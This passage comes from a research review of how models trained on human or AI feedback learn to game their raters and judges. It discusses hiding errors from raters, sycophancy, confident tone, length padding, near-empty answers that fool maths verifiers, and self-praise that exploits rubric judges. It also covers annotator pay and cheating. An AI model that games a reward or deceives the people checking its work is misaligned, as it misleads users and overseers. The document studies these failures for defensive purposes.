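Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. The rater values a working installation at 10 points, a failure reported in the log at −5, a hidden failure at −15 (because somebody has to track it down later) and no attempt at 0. If she thinks there is a probability $q$ that a silent log hides a failure, she scores a silent log at $-15q$. Hiding errors therefore earns more reward than reporting them whenever

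$$-15q > -5, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

At $q = 0.1$ the rater gives a silent log −1.5 points. An assistant that hides its errors then averages 4.25 points and one that reports them averages 2.5, although the true value of hiding errors is −2.5. The rater has been honest and careful throughout, and her only mistake was being a little too trusting about something she couldn't see.

The general result follows from some bookkeeping. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the rater. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overrates its behaviour, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

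$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

If the policy that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. Either the rater overrates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underrates it less, which they call overjustification because the policy has given up real value to make its good work visible.

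Suspicious raters don't solve the problem. In a second example, an installation tool prints nothing when it succeeds. A rater who assumes that no output means the assistant skipped the work will push it towards printing long logs that she doesn't want to read.

This is a proof about idealised training, with unlimited comparisons and a single consistent rater, plus very small simulations in which a formula replaces the rater. It shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly it affects real training. Annotators have one advantage over users, which is that a developer can show them tool logs that users never see, such as those recording the failed booking in the simulated-user experiments. But if a log runs to thousands of lines, annotators again lack the time to read it.

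### What annotators like

Annotators' shared preferences are easier to study, because developers and researchers have published large sets of their labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a simple statistical model to predict from those features which answer the crowdworker chose. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

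Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An otherwise equal answer might win 56% of the time instead of 50%. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

HH-RLHF also falls under the exception Williams and colleagues make to their argument about anonymous raters, because its annotators chatted with the model themselves and could reveal their opinions to it. In these data, agreeing with "the user" can mean agreeing with the person who chooses the better response. Sharma and colleagues don't separate this effect from a general preference for agreeable answers, so we don't know how much it matters.

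Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and depends more on the case. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to assess both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time in validation. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

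| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Public visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the crowdworkers' preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is right. The last column matters most for gaming, and it shows that public voters favoured agreement far more than either group of annotators did. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreement roughly doubled among Chatbot Arena voters, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers.

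This fits the idea that people judge differently when they do it as a job, but the three datasets also contain different prompts and different models' answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rater's role. The crowdworkers also still favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.7 points on contested moral questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that human annotators systematically reward sycophantic responses, but figures like these don't support so broad a claim.

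Models also learn to write longer answers, though the reward model is more responsible for this. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model on WebGPT, a set of human preferences between long answers to questions. Its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also tried replacing the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training.

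Yet the annotators had favoured longer answers only slightly. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the problem lay mainly in the reward model, which had relied too heavily on a weak pattern in the labels. When they balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little besides length from those labels. The preference is also slight in the newer human comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, where chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A policy that pads its answers to score higher with such a reward model is exploiting the model's error, and the annotators themselves might well reject the padding.

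A confident tone, by contrast, changes what annotators believe. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers on Prolific to mark errors in the answers, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer.

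Inattention is an unlikely cause. In the first part of the study, the researchers mixed in answers to the wrong prompt, and the crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also gave factual errors much less weight than refusals in their overall quality scores, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. Some of that correlation may be reasonable, because a confident tone is more justified when an answer is good.

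A policy could exploit this preference without knowing anything about its rater, but it is less certain that policies do so. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but they call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. The recent paper *Reward Bias Substitution* names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be linked to a correction for length, so a developer who stops a model from padding its answers may push it to sound more confident instead.

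### How strong is the direct evidence?

The evidence that models learn to game paid annotators is fairly weak. Annotators' tastes are real and the incentive follows from theory, but only one of these studies, the one with the missing stories, measured real people becoming easier to fool. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already caused problems in deployed products. But they attribute those problems to user feedback, and doubt that standard training on annotators' labels causes them to any great extent.

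The lack of a comparable scandal involving annotators is only mildly reassuring. When a chatbot flatters millions of users, some of them complain, but Wen and colleagues point out that an answer that fools a careful annotator may also fool the developer who spot-checks it.

A better experiment would give the policy and the annotators everything they need to recognise a correct answer, train the policy on those annotators' labels over several rounds, and measure the same annotators' false-positive rate before and after training. Half the annotators could chat with the model and the other half could rate strangers' conversations with it, which would also test whether anonymity protects them.

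## How do pay and working conditions shape annotators' labels?

Wen and colleagues could pay their evaluators more for correct judgments because they already knew the answers. A company that buys preference labels usually doesn't know them, so it pays for what it can measure, such as finished tasks, hours logged or agreement with other annotators. Annotators can then earn more by raising those numbers, even if their labels get worse. This can happen regardless of what the policy has learned.

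### What each pay rule rewards

Annotators paid a piece rate earn more by working faster. If a platform pays $1.50 per comparison, an annotator who spends six minutes reading each one carefully earns $15 an hour, while one who glances at each for two minutes earns $45. If nobody checks the work, annotators can earn the most by clicking at random.

If reviewers reject labels that look wrong, annotators need choices that are easy to defend, and they can make them in seconds by picking the longer, tidier or more confident answer. Relying on these surface cues is probably worse for training than clicking at random, because consistent errors don't cancel out.

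Hourly pay gives annotators no reward for rushing, so companies add time limits. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. She was not paid for any task that exceeded the limit. Under that rule, an annotator who needs longer to check an answer earns more by guessing within the time allowed.

Her experience seems to be common. Journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

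Annotators also have little protection if a reviewer dislikes their work. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, can suspend payments during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason. Losing an account is a serious threat to people with little money. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* cites research in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills and 22% had experienced homelessness. Annotators in that position have good reason to avoid any label that a reviewer might question. Reviewers' standards may also be hard to guess. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists unclear evaluation metrics among workers' problems, along with time pressure and inadequate training.

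Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. A separate lawsuit accuses Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, of deducting hours before paying people. These accounts are evidence that the incentives exist, but they don't measure how much damage the incentives do, because none compares labels before and after a change in pay or time limits.

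Scoring annotators by their agreement with colleagues can also reward them for ignoring errors they notice. Suppose an annotator spots an invented statistic in the more confident of two answers, but expects 70% of her colleagues to miss it and prefer that answer. If she earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect a 70% chance of the bonus if she picks the confident answer and only 30% if she picks the one she thinks is better. The example is hypothetical, but Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors in confident answers. If all the annotators guess what the majority will say, agreement rises, and the developer may mistake that for better data.

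A contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted in an interview with the news site 404 Media to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Deliberately reversed labels do more damage than random ones. Suppose careful annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are random instead, the better answer wins 74% of comparisons. If that fifth comes from annotators who reverse their real choices, it wins 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05 in the first case and to 0.75 in the second. The better answer still wins most comparisons in both cases, so a reward model with enough data can learn the right order.

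Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite earlier work that found that more than 20% of labels in many preference datasets were noisy. They don't assume bad intentions, since tired or underqualified annotators also produce poor labels.

Developers often buy labels through a vendor, so they may know little about how annotators work. Lambert describes a typical contract in which data arrives in weekly batches for six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. He also says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

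### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Annotators can also save effort by giving the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated a summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text. Summaries are especially easy to give to a chatbot, though, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the result applies to other tasks.

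Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for preference labelling, but the practice exists. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for it. Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, though this is an insider's impression rather than a measured rate.

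Two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media worked through Mercor. The company says its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. It also requires time-tracking software, partly to stop people from using AI to critique AI. Its spokeswoman acknowledged in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that some workers had been caught doing this.

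Annotators who use chatbots to do their work are difficult to catch. The internal guidelines describe AI detectors as unreliable and tell reviewers to look instead at the overall pattern of someone's work. Warning signs include repetitive wording, heavy use of the em dash and unusually fast work. The first two appear only in written comments, so an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and waits a few minutes before clicking will show none of these signs. Reviewers must also keep the reasons for their suspicions secret, because people who know the signs can hide them. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest contractor unable to answer the accusation.

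This practice means that the developer has bought AI feedback without knowing it. That is a more direct concern than model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-generated data get worse. News coverage has connected the practice with model collapse, but a preference label is only a choice between two answers. AI feedback can work well, as the RLAIF comparison on summarisation and dialogue showed. But developers who set up an AI judge know which model it uses and what instructions it has, and can test it before relying on it. None of this is possible when a chatbot's choice arrives under a contractor's name. The chatbot may even be an earlier version of the model being trained, with some of the same blind spots. If the developer later uses these "human" labels to check an AI judge, it may be comparing one AI model with another.

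### Golden questions as a contract

Golden questions are labelling tasks with known answers, which a company mixes in with the ordinary ones. They work as a contract if the annotator earns a bonus for getting them right. Suppose there are four golden questions, each with two options, and the bonus $B$ depends on answering all four correctly. Someone who guesses passes with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%. A careful annotator who is right 95% of the time passes with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Care is worthwhile if

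$$(0.95^4 - 0.5^4)\,B \approx 0.75\,B > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the extra effort. If careful work on the whole batch takes another hour, and she values that hour at $15, the bonus has to be at least $20.

This rule punishes small lapses heavily. An annotator who reads four-fifths of the tasks and guesses the rest is right 86% of the time and passes 55% of the time, which lowers her expected bonus by a third compared with reading everything. But reading a fifth of the tasks instead of guessing them all raises her chance of passing only from 6% to 12%. The contract therefore gives a discouraged annotator little reason to try a bit harder.

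A careful annotator also loses the bonus 19% of the time through ordinary mistakes. If the company requires only three correct answers out of four, she passes about 99% of the time, but a guesser now passes 31% of the time. The expected reward for being careful falls to $0.67B$, and the bonus has to rise to a little over $22.

Adding golden questions helps less when annotators can adjust their effort to the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can't observe how much effort an annotator chooses to make. If her effort were fixed, the variance of the test result would fall exponentially with the number of questions $n$. But when the test is very accurate, she can cut her effort until she is only just above the pass mark, where luck again affects whether she passes. The variance then falls only in proportion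 to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Instead of an all-or-nothing bonus, companies can pay for each correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that this brings the company closer, at a faster rate, to the result it would get if it could observe effort perfectly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. In the four-question example, paying $8.33 per correct answer gives the careful annotator the same $15 advantage, because she expects 3.8 correct answers and the guesser expects two. But the guesser then earns nearly $17 on average for guessing, so the company would need to lower the base pay to compensate.

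All of this assumes that annotators can't recognise the golden questions. If they can, they only need to be careful on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend golden questions that look like the others and have clear answers, and they tested this with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. For half the participants, the golden questions looked ordinary. The other half got the same two questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by passing both checks.

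| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, if passed | Accuracy on the other seven, if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as a check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones more clearly, but with only 45 people in each group, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. Even the people who failed did far better than guessing, so few of them can have been clicking at random. One labelled check told participants to choose a response that encouraged online harassment, so anyone who followed the main instruction and chose the safer response would have failed it.

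The experiment is a rare test of a payment scheme on real preference labelling. It shows that golden questions can help to identify people whose other labels are less accurate. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it and there was no comparison group without it.

Golden questions also seem to be a poor defence against annotators who use chatbots. For these questions, the researchers chose comparisons about which a reward model was almost certain. Those are probably the easiest for a chatbot too, so an annotator who had one do the whole job would be likely to pass.

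### When there is no right answer

The tasks that preference labels are meant for rarely have a clear right answer. If one annotator prefers a brief reply and another a warm one, neither has made a mistake. Judging annotators by the finished model doesn't help either, because the model learns from many people's labels at once, often mixed with AI-generated data.

Companies often have an expert relabel a sample and see how often the annotator agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this can fail. In their model, the annotator considers a share $\eta$ of the tasks carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful annotator would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and the expert would prefer it with probability $p_e$, they agree on that comparison with probability

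$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An annotator who guesses agrees with the expert 50% of the time. When both probabilities are 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees 90.5% of the time, so a short audit can tell the two apart. When both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees 52% of the time, and telling them apart takes a very long audit.

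The researchers estimated how many labels an expert would have to check in four existing preference datasets. For three of them, the estimate was 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert could end up redoing a large part of the work. A company that could afford this could hire the experts as annotators instead, but it would then need a way to check their labels.

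Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice. If a careful annotator changes her mind with probability $\delta/2$, the two labels match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches her own earlier label 95% of the time, while a guesser still does so only 50% of the time. These rates don't depend on whether the expert shares her tastes or whether other people find the comparison close. In the researchers' calculations, this method needed fewer checks than expert review over a wide range of conditions. However, the calculations used existing data and preference models, not a trial with annotators.

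Checking annotators with repeated questions assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will someone who asks a chatbot that gives the same answer each time. Repeated questions therefore catch random clicking but miss consistent shortcuts, which are more dangerous for training. They can also penalise an honest annotator whose judgment shifts as she gets tired.

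### Paying for honest opinions

Economists have studied how to pay for honest reports when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) connects two of their ideas, peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, with preference training.

Peer prediction uses an annotator's choice to forecast a colleague's choice, then pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose that, on average, 30% of annotators prefer answer B to answer A. An annotator who prefers B takes her own preference as some evidence that B is appealing, so she expects a colleague to choose it with probability 40%. One who prefers A expects this with probability of about 26%. Under a simple bonus for agreement, the annotator who prefers B would earn more on average by lying, since a colleague is still more likely to choose A.

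With peer prediction, the company turns a report of B into a 40% forecast that the colleague will choose B, and a report of A into a 26% forecast. It pays $1 minus the squared error, counting the colleague's choice as 1 for B and 0 for A. The annotator who prefers B expects to earn 76 cents by telling the truth and 74 cents by lying. The company would have to make that two-cent difference much larger for careful reading to be worthwhile.

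The company must also know these probabilities in advance, and annotators must see the situation in roughly the same way. Even then, annotators can earn more by coordinating. If everyone reports A without reading anything, each earns about 93 cents, compared with an average of 79 cents when everyone is honest. Annotators who all use the same chatbot could end up coordinating in a similar way without speaking to each other.

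Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the company to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn something for accurate predictions and more for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% choose B but the group's average prediction was 30%, an annotator who chose B scores $\ln(0.40/0.30)$, or 0.29. Someone who chose A scores $\ln(0.60/0.70)$, or −0.15.

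This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers B therefore expects B to be more popular than the group predicts. The argument only works if the group is large and its members start with similar beliefs and assume that the others are honest. Annotators must also make a prediction with every label, which takes time and may be tedious. Rawat presents both methods as relevant to preference training but cites no trial of either on preference labels.

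### Annotators who want to steer the model

Paying annotators for effort does little to stop those who want to influence the model. An annotator might read every answer carefully and then exaggerate her preferences to move the model towards her own views. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem without relying on payments, which they consider impractical in many cases. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

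One of their proofs uses an example with two annotators, to which I have added invented labels to make the numbers easier to follow. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as the second likes it. Their reports on warmth then cancel out, and B wins. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5, so the model is worse for the two of them overall.

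Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that annotators can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences in this way. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the value the model could have provided to the group.

A fully strategyproof method can also produce a much worse policy for the group. With $k$ annotators, its worst-case value to the group is at most $1/k$ of what the best policy would achieve. For the 40 annotators OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is one-fortieth. The proof uses a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options does badly when both are poor. Ordinary annotators may agree far more than this worst case assumes, so the bound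 doesn't predict a typical loss.

The researchers propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each quality, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. If three annotators give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third then claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises from about 0.5 to nearly 34, but the median stays at 0.5.

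This makes the method approximately strategyproof, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more labels. The method assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known qualities and that the policy can adjust each quality independently. The second assumption is doubtful for language, where adding warmth often adds length. The method can also require far more data, because one part of the guaranteed limit on lost quality is proportional to the number of annotators divided by the square root of the number of labels each provides. Keeping that part constant with twice as many annotators takes four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total.

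Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but did not run a trial with real annotators. It is also unclear how often paid annotators try to steer a model. The contractor who sometimes picked the worst output doubted that it made much difference, which sounds more like indifference than an attempt to steer the model. If steering becomes common, using a median would limit any one person's influence, but it would limit an honest annotator with unusual expertise in the same way as a manipulator.

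## Do models trained on AI feedback game the AI judge?

Models trained on AI feedback can game the judge, and researchers have shown this more directly than they have for paid annotators. Several teams trained language models against AI judges and found that the judge's scores kept rising while quality, measured by an answer key or a stronger judge, stalled or fell. In one case the model ended up answering maths problems with a single punctuation mark. However, the experiments mostly used small models, and hardly any asked people to rate the results.

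### How developers set up an AI judge

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, using an AI judge that applied one fixed list of principles to every request. A comparison of RLAIF with RLHF followed in 2023. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent move from general principles to a separate rubric for each prompt.

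A rubric is a weighted checklist. The judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A checklist is easier to inspect than a single "quality" score, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. Suppose a rubric about two medicines gives 5 points for warning the patient not to combine them and 2 points for each of six easier items, such as listing side effects. An answer that omits the warning but covers everything else scores 12 out of 17, while one that gives the warning and three of the easier items scores 11. Training would favour the answer without the warning, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

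Some judges compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. This takes longer, because eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training with comparisons took roughly six times as long as training with scores. Judges also differ in whether they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

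In mathematics, the developer often gives the judge the correct answer, so the judge only has to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent. A simple program can also compare the answers, but it may not recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". The programs that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Accuracy to Robustness* rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A judge that has the correct answer should be hard to fool, so its failures are especially informative.

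### Flaws that judges already have

AI judges can favor an answer because of its position in a pair, its length or its confident tone, or because they or a related model wrote it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have reported policies exploiting judges with long answers, flattery and self-praise.

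A policy can exploit some of these biases more easily than others. It doesn't control which answer the judge sees first, so if the developer shuffles the order, that bias mostly adds noise. Self-preference, a judge's bias towards text from itself or related models, should matter less in training than in testing. When the same policy writes every answer in a group, a bonus for a familiar style largely cancels out, although training could still pull the policy towards the judge's style. The bonus doesn't cancel out in tests where the judge compares the policy with another company's model.

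Preference leakage, a term researchers introduced in 2025, is a related problem in which a judge favours a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The favoured model can look better than it is without having learned to exploit the judge. A policy can exploit length and tone more easily because it can vary them from one answer to the next.

Most surprisingly, some judges accept answers with almost nothing in them. Huang and colleagues paired each of 471 maths problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, and gave the judges the correct answer to each problem. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted three of these kinds.

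| Judge | Punctuation only | Claim to be correct, no working | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 77.9% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| The DeepSeek model, fine-tuned as a judge | 29.5% | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter maths model was far easier to fool than the general model of the same size. The smallest judge in the table, xVerify, was almost never fooled. It gives a verdict without writing anything first, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning other judges write before deciding.

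Newer judges can have the same flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year. The one with 35 billion parameters accepted one punctuation-only answer on 84.7% of problems. The one with 27 billion accepted each of the worthless answers they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Flaws that training finds

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a program to check each answer and an AI judge to recheck those the program rejected. With the original DeepSeek model from the table as the judge, the policy reached 57.3% on a set of maths benchmarks, versus 55.0% with the program alone. They saw no sign of gaming, although this judge accepted nearly a quarter of the punctuation-only answers.

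They then fine-tuned the same judge to make it more accurate, and it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49%. But after about 450 rounds of training, the policy's reward suddenly jumped while the correctness of its answers, which GPT-4o checked against the answer key, fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, though the researchers hadn't taught it to do either.

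Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. Training can only reinforce a trick that the policy sometimes produces and the judge sometimes accepts. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, produces the trick at rate $p$, and the judge accepts it with false-positive rate $f$, then the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

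$$N \times p \times f$$

Suppose the policy produces 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.4% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.9. The judge is more vulnerable to the second flaw, but the policy should start exploiting the first one sooner. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their results would put the start of exploitation at around step 90 for the first flaw and just after step 300 for the second.

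To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 36 main runs with seven judges. The original policy produced only 19 examples of all 14 kinds of trick in 174,760 answers, so they replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of its fine-tuning examples with each kind. They rotated these percentages between runs, so that a trick common in one run was rare in another while the judge's flaws stayed the same. They measured both rates and recorded the exposure of every trick before reinforcement learning began.

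The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick to become common was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy produced a trick multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two, and in five it had neither.

Those 12 successes aren't fully independent, because the runs shared three fine-tuned starting models. In six further runs, each from its own starting model, the researchers planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would take off first in all six. One of these runs closely resembles the invented example above. The policy produced one trick 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy produced the other 0.6% of the time, and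 the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The more common trick took off first, at step 60.

The false-positive rate alone predicted whether a policy would ever exploit a trick nearly as well as exposure did, scoring 0.937 against 0.974 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Exposure predicts only the start of exploitation. In some runs, another trick took over later because the judge accepted it more often. When the researchers repeated two runs with the winning trick blocked, exploitation of a different trick began only 10 and 20 steps later.

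All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps to explain this. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a trick earns the only reward among eight answers, its adjusted reward is 2.47. If six of the eight answers are rewarded, the adjusted reward is only 0.54, so training reinforces the trick much less. In the actual runs, an accepted trick got about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

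The results also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges, the original DeepSeek model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original judge in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two particular near-empty answers 63% and 61% of the time, while the original accepted them 13% and 37% of the time. Ordinary test sets contain so few near-empty answers that a judge can accept most of them and still score very well.

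The study's main weakness is that the researchers planted the tricks. These tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the policy never exploited the judge in the three runs without them. The experiments also cover only one small policy, 300 steps of training, and maths problems with whole-number answers that the judge could check against a reference. They show which planted trick training will find first, but not how often an ordinary policy finds one by itself. Huang and colleagues' larger policy did find tricks without planting, but it trained for longer. A developer also cannot calculate the exposure of a trick that nobody has thought to test.

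### Open-ended tasks

Most AI feedback is for tasks without an answer key. To study gaming on such tasks, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the scoring. One AI judge scored answers against a rubric, and another added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, good wishes or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias at a time.

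The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. In the health task, ordinary training raised its benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The researchers think the policy didn't exploit the bias in the other two combinations because it rarely produced the rewarded feature in those tasks, which fits the idea of exposure.

Their results also suggest that a model learns to exploit a bias sooner if the rewarded habit tends to accompany good answers. On the instruction-following task, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise in a successful answer were only about half those in a failed one, and exploitation began at step 478. Ordinary training was already making the rewarded words more common and self-praise less common.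 This pattern comes from only six runs, but it could make some gaming hard to notice, because the gaming and the real improvement would start together.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges' existing flaws without adding new ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then checked the answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three models rejected.

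| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
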